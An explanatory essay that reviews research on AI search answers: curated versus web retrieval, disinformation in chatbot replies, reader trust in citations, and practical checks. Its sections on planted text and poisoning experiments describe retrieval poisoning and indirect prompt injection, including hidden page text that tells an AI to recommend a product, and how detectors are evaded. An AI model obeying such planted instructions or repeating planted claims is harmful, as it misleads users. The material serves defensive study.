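A developer can avoid many bad pages by letting the model search only documents that experts have approved. Evrópuvefur, the University of Iceland's information service about the European Union, is a good test of this approach's benefits and drawbacks. *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (Einarsson, Einarsson and colleagues, 2026) describes a study done in the months before a referendum, scheduled for 29 August 2026, on whether Iceland should resume talks about joining the EU. The researchers put 287 questions about the debate to Google's Gemini models. In one setup, the model answered from about 670 articles that experts had written between 2011 and 2013, and in the other it searched the web.

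Five social science students with a background in EU affairs reviewed 449 of the answers. Some answers had more than one reviewer, so most of the percentages below are shares of reviews. The last three rows cover only the reviews in which the answer addressed the question.

| | Curated articles | Open web |
|---|---|---|
| Answered the question | 48.5% | 91.5% |
| Answers with at least one flagged source | 6% | 35% |
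| Factually accurate | 89% | 85% |
| Relevant sources | 78% | 65% |
| Publishable with minor edits | 87% | 72% |

The curated articles were good but often didn't cover the question. In that case the model usually replied that its material was insufficient, which is better than a guess. When it did answer, reviewers were more likely to consider the answer publishable than one based on web search. But web search still produced a publishable answer to the question more often, in about 66% of reviews compared with 42% for the curated articles (the first row multiplied by the last).

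The two rates of flagged sources aren't directly comparable because reviewers could flag a curated article only for being outdated, and a web page only for being untrustworthy or irrelevant. Of the 110 flags on web pages, 87 were for untrustworthiness. In written comments, reviewers most often complained about partisan outlets, opinion pieces, and second-hand reports cited when the original was available. Most flags reflect one person's opinion, since two reviewers both flagged a source in only six answers.

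Web answers with a flagged source scored about as well as other web answers on language and on how well they addressed the question. So a reader couldn't have spotted the weak sources from the quality of the writing.

The instructions for web search already told the model to avoid blogs and partisan sites, and listed trusted sites to prefer. Einarsson and colleagues tested the list's effect by removing it. The share of citations that went to the listed sites was 12% without the list and 21% with it, so most citations went to other sites even when the model had the list.

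A developer could enforce the list in the search software instead, so that the model never receives pages from other sites. This would keep out most unvetted pages, including planted ones, but leave more questions unanswered. Somebody has to keep the list up to date, and whoever does so decides which views the service can draw on. Einarsson and colleagues consider that an uncomfortable position for a public body. As a cheaper improvement, they suggest letting web search use the service's own articles as well.

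Checking a system's sources once may not be enough either. In its 287 web answers, the service never cited RÚV, Iceland's public broadcaster and most widely used news source. In the experiment with the list, the same model and search tool cited RÚV 50 times with the list and 50 times without it. That experiment was run a few days apart from the main run and required a different citation format. Apparently such small changes can affect which sources a system cites.

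### Planted text

Retrieval poisoning means planting text where a system will retrieve it, to change the system's answers. The planted text has to rank high enough for the search to return it and then lead the model to give the answer the attacker wants. Anyone can publish a page on the open web, but an attacker who targets a company's assistant first needs a way to add or edit a document in the collection it searches.

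Thomas Germain, who co-hosts a BBC technology podcast, showed how easily a false source can be planted. He published a blog post called "The Best Tech Journalists at Eating Hot Dogs", in which he came first in a South Dakota championship he had invented. According to the Miami Herald, he searched Google a day later for the best hot-dog-eating tech journalists. Google's AI Overview listed him first and cited his victory.

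Germain's page had almost no competition because nobody else had written about the subject. Researchers call such a gap a data void. Google replied that most examples of this kind are "unrealistic searches that people wouldn't actually do", and that its protections keep out the overwhelming majority of spam. The hot dog search is unrealistic, but many realistic questions also have few good sources, such as whether a new product works or what happened an hour ago.

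Systems also differ in how easily a planted page fools them. *AI Search Is Being Infiltrated by Content Farms* describes an experiment in which the marketing software company Ahrefs invented a luxury brand, published a story about it and questioned eight AI search tools. Perplexity and Gemini answered wrongly 37% to 39% of the time, and ChatGPT less than 7%.

A planted page can contain instructions instead of false facts. Text hidden from human visitors might tell any AI system that reads the page to recommend a certain product. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. It can work because the model receives the user's request and the retrieved page as one stream of text, and may treat a sentence from the page as part of the request. If the model can send messages or open files, a hidden instruction could do more harm than a wrong answer would.

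### Poisoning experiments

*PoisonedRAG* (2024) introduced the best-known version of the attack. In its tests, planting five texts for each target question in a collection of millions produced the attacker's chosen answer 90% of the time. The size of the collection offers little protection because the model receives only the few highest-ranked passages. If a system retrieves five passages, all five could be planted texts.

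Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, repeated the attack on 100 HotpotQA questions, using a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and five retrieved passages. The attacker's chosen phrase appeared in 17 answers with no planted passages, 60 with one and 96 with five. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters did little better, with 57 for one planted passage and 95 for five. In almost every successful attack, a single planted passage was enough.

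Those counts overstate the harm, because an answer can mention the attacker's phrase while rejecting it. When a model judge counted only answers that endorsed the false claim, the smaller model's total with one planted passage fell from 60 to 35. Both Llama models are also much weaker than current assistants. The experiments show that the attack works if the planted text reaches the model, but they don't measure how often that happens on the live web.

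### False news claims

News is a better guide to what happens on the live web, because governments and others already publish false stories in bulk. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) describes a Moscow-based network of websites called Pravda, which published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, apparently to influence chatbots more than human readers.

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, regularly asks the leading chatbots about false claims in the news. Its *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reports that the chatbots repeated the false claim in 18% of replies in August 2024 and 35% in August 2025. NewsGuard attributes the rise to web search, which the chatbots adopted between those dates.

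| | August 2024 | July 2025 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated the false claim | 18% | 20% | 35% |
| Gave no answer | 31% | 5% | 0% |
| Corrected the claim | 51% | 75% | 65% |

The chatbots also corrected more false claims in 2025, because they had almost stopped refusing to answer. Among actual answers, the share that repeated a false claim rose from 26% (18 out of 69) to 35%, so it did not double. NewsGuard's broader failure rate, which includes refusals, fell from 49% to 35%.

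The monthly figures vary too much for two of them to show a trend. NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025) gives a broad failure rate of 25% for July, down from 40% in June. Euronews (2025) reports that Perplexity's rate of false claims rose from zero in 2024 to 46% in August 2025, while the rate for Mistral's chatbot stayed at 37%. In NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor — January 2026* (2026), the rate for 11 chatbots was just over 28%, based on only ten claims. NewsGuard asks only about claims it already knows to be false, so these rates don't apply to ordinary questions about the news.

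A page of search results, often the alternative to a chatbot, can also mislead. For *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), the American broadcaster NPR worked with NewsGuard on 30 questions based on false stories from Russia, China and Iran. Half the questions were worded as if the story were true, such as why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. In July 2026, six chatbots with web access corrected the false story about three quarters of the time. They left it completely unchallenged less often than the first page of search results did. The AI summaries above search results did worse than the results themselves, and Microsoft Bing's summaries failed to correct the story most of the time.

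The answers also depend on whether anyone has published a correction yet. From February 2026, Full Fact questioned three Gemini models, ChatGPT and Grok just before publishing its fact checks, and again afterwards. Its results, published in August, include 39 major errors in five months, 33 before the fact check appeared and 6 after. All the models that had described an AI-generated picture of a broken aircraft window as real gave the correct answer once the fact check was online, but two Gemini models continued to describe a fake image of the Earth as real.

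Full Fact doesn't give the number of questions, so we can't calculate an error rate from the 39 errors. Many of the questions were about images and videos, which models can misidentify even when they haven't retrieved a bad page. OpenAI objected that Full Fact had used a developer service and supplied links to social media posts instead of the image files. Google said that the Gemini models were out of date, and that its website consistently corrected the same claims when the company retested them.

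### Reliability weighting and filters

A system can give each source a weight instead of accepting or excluding it. A health ministry might count for more than an anonymous blog, so the blog is less likely to override it. This helps when good and bad sources disagree, but not in a data void, where the bad source is the only one. Weighting also puts new and little-known sites at a disadvantage, even if they are right. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026) adds that such methods compare sources with one another without checking the facts against an outside authority.

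An attacker can also imitate a reputable source. A network of pro-Russian sites spread a video that imitated the French magazine *Le Point* and claimed that thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment. When NPR asked Meta AI about this, it replied that the claim came from a report by *Le Point*, which had never published one. Giving the magazine a high weight as a source would have made this answer look more reliable.

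Filters are meant to remove planted passages before they reach the model. Some flag unusual wording, and others flag passages whose search scores stand out from the rest. Dahal and Xiong tested two detectors based on search scores. With one planted passage per HotpotQA question, each detector caught 59 of the 60 answers that contained the attacker's phrase. With five planted passages, neither caught any of the 96, probably because the planted passages no longer stood out.

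Published results for filters often overstate how well they work. Kumar and Sahaym (2026), in *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, examined 21 evaluations of defences and found at least eight in which the planted passages contained the target question word for word. Real attackers needn't leave that clue. When the researchers removed it, the share of planted passages that one filter missed rose from 19% to 76%. Twelve of the 21 evaluations didn't report how often the filter blocked harmless passages.

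That omission matters because planted passages are rare in most collections. Suppose one in 1,000 retrieved passages is planted, and a filter catches 95% of planted passages but also blocks 5% of harmless ones. Among 100,000 passages, it will block 95 planted ones and 4,995 harmless ones, so 98% of the passages it blocks are harmless. In tests by Kumar and Sahaym, a filter that looks for contradictions between passages wrongly blocked 42% of harmless documents. It also took about seven seconds per question on an ordinary desktop processor.

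Results against a fixed set of planted texts also don't predict how well a filter will work against an attacker who adapts. *RAGuard* (2026) reports no successful attacks on its defended system in some tests, but warns that this is not a guarantee. Plain keyword search resisted nearly all of the same planted texts without other defences, because the researchers had written them to fool vector search.

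### Answering from each source separately

A system can also have the model answer from each passage separately and then compare the answers. If one passage in five is planted, it can change only one of the five answers, and the other four can outvote it. If the model reads all five together, a persuasive false passage can affect the whole answer. *PRA-RAG* (2026) describes a way of combining passages with a mathematical limit on how far planted ones can shift the result.

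Dahal and Xiong tested a version that combines keywords from the separate answers. On Natural Questions, with one planted passage, it cut answers that endorsed the false claim from 42 in 100 to 20 in 100. With five planted passages, more than half of the answers the judge could classify still endorsed it. A vote can't help when most of the passages are planted, and many copies of one false page could have the same effect.

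The method needs a separate model call for every passage, and it works badly when the answer is spread over several documents, as it often is in HotpotQA. On that dataset, with one planted passage, the method removed the attacker's phrase from 15 answers but introduced it into 15 others.

Another system, TrustRAG, filters the passages and then has the model compare what remains with its own memory. It did much better, reducing endorsements from 35 to 11 in 100 on HotpotQA and from 42 to 7 in 100 on Natural Questions. But when the passages were harmless, its answers were often too vague for the judge to decide whether they were right. On HotpotQA this happened in 147 of 200 cases, compared with 80 without the defence. The model's memory may also be out of date.

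Warning the model about unreliable evidence made things worse. Endorsements rose from 35 to 61 in 100 on HotpotQA and from 42 to 55 in 100 on Natural Questions. The experiment used a small model, and a stronger one might respond better, but developers can't assume that a warning is harmless.

### Treating retrieved text as data

The main defence against hidden instructions is to treat retrieved text as information, never as commands. The software marks where each page begins and ends, and developers train the model to follow instructions only from them and the user. Developers can also restrict the model's actions after it reads an unknown page, for example by requiring the user's approval before it sends a message.

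These limits make an assistant slower and less convenient. The boundary between instructions and data isn't always clear, because a user may want the model to follow the steps on a page, such as a guide to installing a program. The defence also doesn't stop planted falsehoods, because they are data rather than instructions. For example, a model that ignored any commands on Germain's blog could still repeat the false claim that he won the contest.

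Tests of poisoning defences likewise provide little evidence about hidden instructions. *PRA-RAG* mainly addresses planted falsehoods, and Kumar and Sahaym's analysis excludes the effects of instructions that reach the model. A system that reads the open web needs protection against both planted falsehoods and hidden instructions.

### Showing disagreement to the reader

When sources conflict, the assistant can present both versions and attribute each to its source, so the reader knows that the answer is in dispute. The system has to look for disagreement deliberately, because models' stated confidence barely falls when the passages they retrieve contradict each other. It also has to find a source that disagrees, so this approach would not have helped with the hot-dog contest.

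When an assistant presents two conflicting versions side by side, readers have to decide which to believe. This can also make a planted claim look as credible as a well-established fact, so the assistant should explain what each version is based on. ChatGPT did this in NPR's test when asked how many people had signed a petition against Taiwan's president. It replied that the numbers seemed to come from Chinese state media and affiliated accounts, not from audited data.

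The warning also has to come early. In its answer about the Ukrainian soldiers, Meta AI mentioned that it couldn't find official confirmation, but only in the sixth paragraph and at the end. A reader who stopped after the opening would have seen the false story and the name of a respected magazine without the warning.

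## How readers respond to citations

Readers may trust an answer more just because it has a citation, even if they don't use the citation to check it. Ideally, citations would make readers more likely to accept right answers and less likely to accept wrong ones. If they make readers more likely to accept both, they increase trust without helping readers tell the two apart.

Suppose an assistant answers 100 questions and gets 80 right. A reader who sees no citations accepts three quarters of the right answers and three quarters of the wrong ones. The table compares her mistakes with those she might make if the answers had citations.

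| | Right answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted | Total mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No citations | 20 | 15 | 35 |
| Citations that only reassure her | 12 | 17 | 29 |
| Citations that help her spot errors | 12 | 8 | 20 |

In the second row, she accepts 85% of the answers. She makes fewer mistakes in total because most of the answers are right, but she accepts two more wrong ones. If only 20 of the 100 answers were right, the same increase in trust would raise her total from 65 mistakes to 71. In the third row, she accepts 85% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones, or 76 answers in total. That is almost the same number as without citations, so a measure of her average trust would not show the improvement.

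### Trust in answers with links

Most experiments on citations measure average trust. The largest described here, *Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025), recruited 4,927 American adults in March and April 2024. Each participant read Google's AI answers to nine questions on subjects such as gun control, inflation and vaccines. They rated every answer for accuracy, believability, bias, completeness and trustworthiness, and the average of the five ratings gave a trust score from 1 to 7. Everyone read the same text, but the researchers varied its presentation. The table shows how the scores changed.

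| Compared with a plain AI answer | Trust | Willingness to share |
|---|---|---|
| Links to sources | +0.09 | +0.12 |
| Coloured highlighting of uncertain parts | −0.16 | −0.18 |
| A note on how many users found it helpful | +0.02 | +0.02 |
| An explanation of how AI search works | −0.01 | +0.01 |
| Same text presented as an ordinary search result | +0.04 | +0.14 |

Only the links and the highlighting clearly affected trust. The links changed it by only about a tenth of a point, on a scale where individual ratings commonly differed by more than a point.

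The researchers also tested whether bad links raise trust less than good ones. For seven of the questions, they showed some participants an answer with one link replaced. The new link was broken for five questions and led to an irrelevant page for the other two. Trust was 0.02 points lower with the bad link, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Li and Aral found no sign that participants noticed the bad links, even though those who received links clicked about once more for every three answers and spent six seconds longer on each answer. This is good evidence that people rarely notice one bad link, but it doesn't show how they would react if every link were bad. The margin of error for the effect of a bad link runs from about −0.05 to +0.01, so a single bad link might have cancelled up to half of the gain from having links.

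One of Google's answers was wrong before the researchers changed anything. The question was how governments fight inflation, but the answer gave measures against deflation (more public spending and lower taxes) and linked to an article called "7 Ways Governments Fight Deflation". Anyone who opened the article could have discovered the mistake, yet this was one of only three questions on which links clearly raised trust.

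In a smaller experiment, reported in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 participants each asked a chatbot based on GPT-4 ten questions of their own choosing. The software cut the answers to three sentences. For some participants, it then searched Google for pages that matched the answer and added one or five of them as numbered citations. Others received random citations, taken from the pages found for other people's questions. Participants could see a citation's web address by hovering over its number.

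People rated their trust in answers without citations at 7.73 on average, on a scale from 1 to 10. They trusted answers with citations more, and valid citations raised trust more than random ones. Five citations raised trust no more than one did. The statistical test comparing the numbers of citations treated about 3,000 ratings as independent, although each person gave ten, so it makes the differences look more certain than they are.

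The gap between valid and random citations is surprising because the two look identical until a reader hovers over the number, which participants did for only 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations. The gap might come from those few answers, or from participants who found one irrelevant address and then distrusted later answers too. It might also reflect differences between the two groups of participants, which had 110 and 87 members.

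Participants gave lower ratings to the answers they checked, but they may have checked those answers because they already doubted them, so this doesn't show that checking lowered their trust. Answers with random citations averaged 7.55 when participants checked them, which was not significantly different from the 7.73 for answers without citations. This suggests that a random citation no longer reassures people once they check it, though their earlier doubts could also explain the result.

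### How often people check

The best evidence on everyday behaviour comes from software that records which pages people open. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) uses the browsing records of 900 American adults in March 2025. Of their 68,879 Google searches, 12,593 produced an AI summary. People clicked a link in the summary on 1% of their visits to those results pages.

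Google users clicked an ordinary search result on 8% of visits with a summary and 15% of visits without one. The summaries may not have caused all of this difference, because Google showed them more often for long searches and for questions. The 1% figure for clicks on links in the summaries may be slightly too low. Pew Research Center collected the summaries some weeks after the searches, when their links might have changed, and counted only the first three links in each.

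Even so, readers click too rarely to catch most errors. Suppose 500 of every 10,000 summaries contain a mistake. Readers would click links in only 100 of the 10,000, so even if all 100 of those summaries were wrong, they could catch at most a fifth of the mistakes.

However, people can check an answer without using its citations. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, gave 199 participants six difficult multiple-choice questions along with a chatbot's answers, three right and three wrong. One question was which individual man-eating animal has killed the most people; the right answer was a tigress from Champawat, and the wrong one was the *Anopheles* mosquito. Participants could question the chatbot further, use a web search button or consult any other source, and a browser extension recorded the pages they opened.

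The researchers separated AI sources, such as other chatbots and search summaries, from ordinary web pages. The two main groups of participants were the 82 who opened at least one ordinary page for every question and the 63 who never opened any. Only 1% of the ordinary pages opened came from links in the chatbot's answers, so most of the checking went through a separate search.

| Study | What counted as checking | How often it happened |
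|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | Clicking a link in Google's AI summary | 1% of visits |
| Ding and colleagues | Moving the mouse over a citation | 10% of cited answers |
| Yazan and colleagues | Opening at least one ordinary web page | About 55% of questions |

These figures measure different actions, and the last one probably overstates how often people check in daily life. Participants had a search button beside every question, earned a small payment for right answers and knew the extension was recording them. Opening a page of search results counted as checking, even if they read nothing further.

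Participants had little to tell them which answers were wrong, and they were no more likely to open an ordinary page when the chatbot was wrong than when it was right. The strongest predictor of whether they opened one was their general trust in chatbots, and those with more trust were much less likely to look elsewhere. Participants were also more likely to open a page if they thought the question was hard for a chatbot.

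### What people say they do

Surveys suggest more clicking than the browsing records do. The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) reports that 4% of all respondents in 27 countries and territories always or often click through from a chatbot to the original news source. The figure is 19% for search engines and 17% for social media. But only 9% of respondents used chatbots for news, so the 4% is about 44% of those users. Because both percentages are rounded, the share could be anywhere from 37% to 53%.

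This doesn't necessarily contradict the 1% from the browsing records. People who get news from chatbots tend to be unusually interested in news, and following up a news story is different from looking up a fact on Google. The Reuters Institute also warns that people may misremember what they do or give the answer that sounds best.

Among people who click through to sources, chatbot users are more likely than search users to say they do so to verify the news or learn about the source. This describes why they click, so it doesn't mean they verify more often. The most common reason was still wanting more detail, at 51% for chatbots and 59% for search. About a third of people who use chatbots for news say they ask the chatbot itself how reliable a source is, which gives them no independent check on the chatbot.

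Self-reports can also understate checking. When Yazan and colleagues asked participants how they had decided whether to trust the chatbot, only 33 described checking every answer, although 82 had opened an ordinary page for every question. Some may not have counted a quick look at search results as checking.

### Too much trust and too little

Underreliance, or rejecting a right answer, may waste a reader's time or leave her with a worse answer. It is harder to notice than overreliance because nothing visibly goes wrong. Yazan and colleagues can compare the two mistakes because every participant saw both right and wrong answers. The table shows how three factors changed the odds of accepting the chatbot's answer. The odds are the chance of accepting divided by the chance of rejecting, so doubling them raises a 60% chance of acceptance to 75%.

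| Factor | Odds of accepting a right answer | Odds of accepting a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in chatbots about 1.2 points higher, on a 7-point scale | × 1.7 | × 2.0 |
| Question about 1.9 points harder for a chatbot, in the participant's opinion | × 0.2 | × 0.15 |
| Warm, enthusiastic chatbot instead of a neutral one | × 1.9 | × 2.1 |

People who trusted chatbots accepted more answers, both right and wrong, and people who thought a question was too hard for the chatbot rejected more of both. The warm chatbot began its answers with "Amazing question!" and used emojis, but gave the same information as the neutral one. The effect of this warmth was statistically clear only for wrong answers.

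Doing the task may have affected how participants rated difficulty and trust. They rated each question's difficulty after answering it, so those who had found a different answer may have called the question hard for that reason. They rated their trust in chatbots at the end, when the chatbot's mistakes may already have lowered it.

Opening more ordinary pages didn't make participants more accurate. One reason may be that the researchers chose questions on which web pages disagree. For example, Colombia has the second-highest plant biodiversity in South America, but Wikipedia's list of megadiverse countries put Venezuela ahead of it.

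Yazan and colleagues suggest checking answers with a second AI source, though the evidence that this helps is weak. Participants who usually consulted more AI sources than other people were more accurate, but participants did no better on questions where they consulted more than usual. The difference in accuracy may come from the kind of person who seeks a second AI opinion. Two chatbots can also make the same mistake when they rely on the same page.

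The evidence suggests that citations mostly reassure readers. They raise trust about as much when one of the links is bad as when all of them are good, and few people open them. They can help the minority who do check, and the ratings given by people who checked random citations suggest that they respond to what they find. But readers can't tell from an ordinary citation which answers need checking. Several researchers have tested designs that help more.

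### Search results beside the answer

Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Catch Me if You Search*, tested whether search results help people recognise errors. They gave each of 560 American participants nine answers: three right, three with minor errors and three with major ones. One group saw only the answers. A second group also saw the top three Google results for each question. The third had to run a search themselves, starting from a query the researchers had typed in. Participants rated the accuracy of each answer from 1 to 5.

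| | Right answer | Minor error | Major error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 3.98 | 3.66 | 3.01 |
| With three search results | 3.99 | 3.37 | 2.65 |
| With their own search | 4.16 | 3.42 | 2.63 |

When search results appeared beside the answer, participants rated wrong answers lower and right answers almost the same. The gap in ratings between right answers and answers with major errors grew from 0.97 to 1.34 points, and to 1.53 when participants searched for themselves. Citations ought to bring the same kind of improvement. Answers with minor errors were still rated about 3.4, above the middle of the scale, so many participants still believed them.

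Unlike citations found after the answer, these results came from a search for the question, so they could contradict the answer. For about nine in ten questions, the results also contained a correct answer.

Searching online can mislead people when good pages are scarce. Yazan and colleagues cite five earlier experiments in which people searched online to judge whether news articles were true. Searching made them 18% to 22% more likely to rate false or misleading articles as true. Search results beside an answer would probably help least for breaking news and little-known subjects, where there are few good pages to find (data voids).

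### Source previews

An assistant can also show the supporting passage next to its answer, so that readers don't have to search the source page. Łajewska and Balog (2026), in *Trust Me on This*, tested this and two other kinds of explanation. They gave participants pairs of answers to the same question, one based on relevant passages and the other on poorer passages or the model's memory. Participants chose the answer they trusted more, then saw the same pair with explanations and chose again.

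Without explanations, participants preferred the better answer in only 84 of 300 comparisons. With explanations, they preferred it in 165. In 69 cases, they switched from the worse answer to the better one:

- 27 switched when links connected each statement to a passage.
- 23 switched when the answer came with a list of supporting passages.
- 19 switched when a note listed what the answer had left out.

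When an answer came from memory, the explanation included an explicit warning that the answer had no traceable origin, so participants didn't have to judge the sources entirely for themselves. The result shows that people respond to an honest warning, but it is weaker evidence that they can evaluate a passage on their own. A real system's explanations would also have to be accurate, because a mistaken one could steer people towards the worse answer.

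The sample was also small, with only 21 people, six of whom made 60% of the comparisons. Even with explanations, participants did not prefer the better answer in 135 of the 300 cases. Their comments suggest that they often valued a clear or practical answer more than a well-sourced one, and several thought sources were unnecessary for matters of opinion, such as which Marvel film is best.

### Highlighting doubtful parts

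A citation looks the same whether the claim beside it is reliable or not, but highlighting can direct readers to the parts of an answer most likely to be wrong. Before testing highlighting, Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*, measured how much people rely on wrong answers. They asked 90 participants to choose between pairs of cars for a delivery business, where the better car was the one with more cargo space for its length. Some participants used ordinary web search, and others used an AI tool based on GPT-3.5 that provided no sources.

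On the first four pairs, participants chose correctly about 95% of the time with the AI tool and 92% with web search, and the AI users took about half as long. For the last pair, the researchers chose a car whose cargo space the AI often got wrong, the Toyota 4Runner. Accuracy on that pair was 47% with the AI tool and 93% with web search. Nobody who received a wrong answer looked up the figure again. Participants rated both tools equally reliable, so most AI users had probably not noticed the mistake.

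In a second experiment, 120 people used a similar tool based on the older GPT-3. One group saw plain answers. Another saw numbers marked in red if the model had given them a probability of 50% or less. A third saw the red marks and also green marks on the more probable numbers. For the pair on which the model tended to be wrong, accuracy was 26% with plain answers, 53% with red marks and 58% with both colours.

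The highlighting worked by prompting people to ask follow-up questions. Among people in the two groups with highlighting who first asked for a full comparison of the two cars, 5 of 24 asked a useful follow-up question about an earlier, easier pair, and 15 of 31 did so about the difficult pair. In the group without highlighting, only 2 of 19 did so on either pair. Accuracy on the easy pairs remained high in all three groups, so the highlighting did not make people reject many right answers.

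The experiment's conditions favoured highlighting, though. Spatharioti and colleagues made sure the tool received the correct measurements before any follow-up question, so asking again helped. They also chose an error where the model's confidence was low. If a model copies an outdated figure from a retrieved page, it may give that figure a high probability, and the error would appear in green. Red marks alone worked nearly as well as both colours, so a developer could leave out the green ones to avoid endorsing such errors.

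Li and Aral found that highlighting lowered trust by 0.16 points, which seems to count against using it. They conclude that highlighting lowers trust whether the confidence shown is high or low, but no group saw only high-confidence marks. Participants saw either orange marks alone, for claims that conflicted with other evidence online, or orange marks together with green ones, for claims with a valid source.

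Trust was 0.34 points lower with orange alone than with both colours. If participants saw the two versions about equally often, the change in trust with both colours was roughly

−0.16 + 0.34/2 = +0.01

which is practically nothing. Nearly all of the fall would then come from the answers with orange marks alone. Some loss of trust is also a sensible response to a warning that other sources disagree. Li and Aral measured trust and not whether participants' beliefs became more accurate, so their result is compatible with the better decisions in the car experiment.

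### Help with long answers

In a long report, highlighting can mark more passages than a reader has time to check. In *U-Lens*, Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026) first asked 12 people to mark whatever seemed doubtful in long AI-generated texts. Participants questioned single words, whole paragraphs and contradictions between sentences. Both very specific details and vague explanations made them suspicious. They often found it hard to decide whether they doubted something, and those who knew little about a subject tended to doubt everything about it.

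The researchers then built U-Lens, a tool that groups the doubtful parts of an answer into items to inspect and ranks them by how much attention they deserve. For each item, it gives information for judging the problem and suggests what to do about it. In a small trial with 18 people who had limited time to check an answer, U-Lens led to more efficient checking, better division of effort and a lower perceived workload than simple confidence marks did. Like any such tool, though, it can draw attention away from errors that it fails to rank highly.

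Developers may have little incentive to adopt designs that help readers recognise errors. Nahar and colleagues also asked participants to rate the language model as a whole, including how helpful and likeable it was. They gave it 3.55 out of 5 when they saw only its answers and about 3.3 when search results had helped them find its mistakes. A company that chose features by user ratings might keep the links, which raise trust slightly even when one is broken, and drop the search results.

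## How far to believe a cited answer, and how to check it

A link beside an answer is evidence that the answer is right only if right answers have links more often than wrong ones do. Many assistants now attach links to nearly every answer. If 91% of an assistant's answers are right and every answer has a link, a reader who doesn't open the links should give any one answer a 91% chance of being right, the same chance she would give it if she hadn't seen the links.

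The name of the cited site is weak evidence of whether an answer is accurate. The Miami Herald reports that Google's AI Overviews cited Facebook 5% of the time when they were accurate and 7% when they were inaccurate. On those figures, a Facebook link lowers a 91% chance of accuracy to about 88%. The reader has to open the page to learn much more.

### What one check is worth

Oumi's test of AI Overviews supplies two of the three numbers needed to work out how far a check should change her mind. About 91% of the answers were right, and the linked pages fully supported 44% of those. The third number is how often a wrong answer looks supported, perhaps because the page is wrong too or because the reader misreads it. Oumi didn't publish this figure, so assume that it is 5%. Then, out of 10,000 answers,

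- 9,100 are right, and the reader finds support for 4,004 of them
- 900 are wrong, and 45 of them look supported

If she finds support, the chance that the answer is right is 4,004 / (4,004 + 45), or about 99%. If she finds none, the answer is one of the other 5,096 right ones or 855 wrong ones, so the chance that it is right is 5,096 / 5,951, or about 86%.

The table shows how much the results depend on the assumptions. The 5% and 30% are guesses. The 60% case represents a harder set of questions but, for simplicity, uses the same 44%.

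| Answers that are right | Wrong answers that look supported | Chance of being right if she finds support | If she finds none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 91% | 5% | 99% | 86% |
| 91% | 30% | 94% | 89% |
| 60% | 5% | 93% | 47% |
| 60% | 30% | 69% | 55% |

A careless check can easily raise the 5% towards 30% or beyond. Webb (2026), in *Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy*, breaks the results down into 4,876 claims from 1,609 overviews. The sources supported about 68% of the claims in right answers and about half of those in wrong ones, so a wrong answer often contains true, well-sourced claims alongside the error. A reader who checks one claim at random and finds support should raise her confidence in the answer only from 91% to about 93%, so she needs to check the claim that answers her question.

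Oumi's 44% is also too low for that kind of check, because Oumi requires support for every claim in the answer, so one unsupported side remark is enough to fail a right answer. If the sources support the main claim in 80% of right answers, finding no support for it would lower the reader's confidence to about 68%, rather than 86%.

### Five checks, in order of value

The early checks are quick and catch the grossest errors, so a reader who is short of time can stop partway down the list.

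1. Open the source. This exposes dead links, invented references and pages about something else. Sometimes the headline is enough. When a Toronto data analyst asked Google when the wrestler Hulk Hogan had died, the AI Overview replied that there were no credible reports of his death. Directly below it was a Daily Mail article headed "Mystery Deepens Over Hulk Hogan's Death".

2. Find the sentence that states the claim. Searching the page for a name or number usually takes seconds. Illingworth (2026), in *AI Invented a Finding in My Own Research Paper*, describes asking Claude to summarise a study of poetry workshops about environmental change. The summary claimed that poetry boosts memory by 27%. The study didn't look at memory, and the figure 27% appears nowhere in it. Asking the assistant to quote the supporting sentence gives the reader something to search for, but the assistant can invent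 the quotation too.

3. Compare qualifiers, dates and numbers. "Some patients" may have become "patients", or a correlation may have become a cause. Illingworth finds this kind of overclaiming more common now than invented references, and cites a 2025 study that compared summaries of 100 medical articles. Those by three AI models were nearly five times as likely as experts' summaries to contain broad generalisations.

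4. Look for an independent second source. If the answer is wrong because the page is wrong, the first three checks will only confirm the mistake. The second source must not have copied the first. For scientific and medical claims, Adriani, a contributor to Quinnipiac University's library help pages, recommends going to the original research study.

5. Ask what the answer left out. A passage on parental leave may have an exception in the next paragraph, or a later study may have reached the opposite result. This check comes last because it has no natural end and works best for people who already know the subject.

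Legal research shows why no single check is enough. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) matches each kind of mistake to what catches it. A free lookup tool can show that a cited case doesn't exist. Only careful reading will show that a real case doesn't support the point. Finding out whether a higher court has overturned the case takes a citator, a service that tracks how later courts have treated a decision. A lawyer who knows the client is the most likely to notice if a brief gives up an argument the client needed.

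### Matching the effort to the stakes

Illingworth estimates that it takes two minutes to open a source and check a figure, and perhaps ten to read around it. Those times give a rough idea of when checking pays. Suppose a reader spends two minutes on every answer and another ten whenever she finds no support, and that the extra reading always settles the matter. With the figures in the first row of the table, she finds no support about 60% of the time, so the average check takes about 8 minutes. It catches an error in 8.55% of answers. The break-even point is

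8 minutes / 0.0855 ≈ 93 minutes

Checking a cited answer is worthwhile if acting on a wrong one would hurt a reader more than losing about an hour and a half. A wrong date in a pub argument wouldn't, but a wrong filing deadline or drug dose easily could. She can save time by checking only the citations for claims her decision depends on, which may be three out of 40 in a report.

The American Bar Association gives lawyers similar guidance. Under its Formal Opinion 512, as quoted by Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, how much checking is needed depends on "the GAI tool and the specific task" (GAI is generative AI). The opinion gives no numbers, so each firm has to set its own rule.

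### Sampling by organisations

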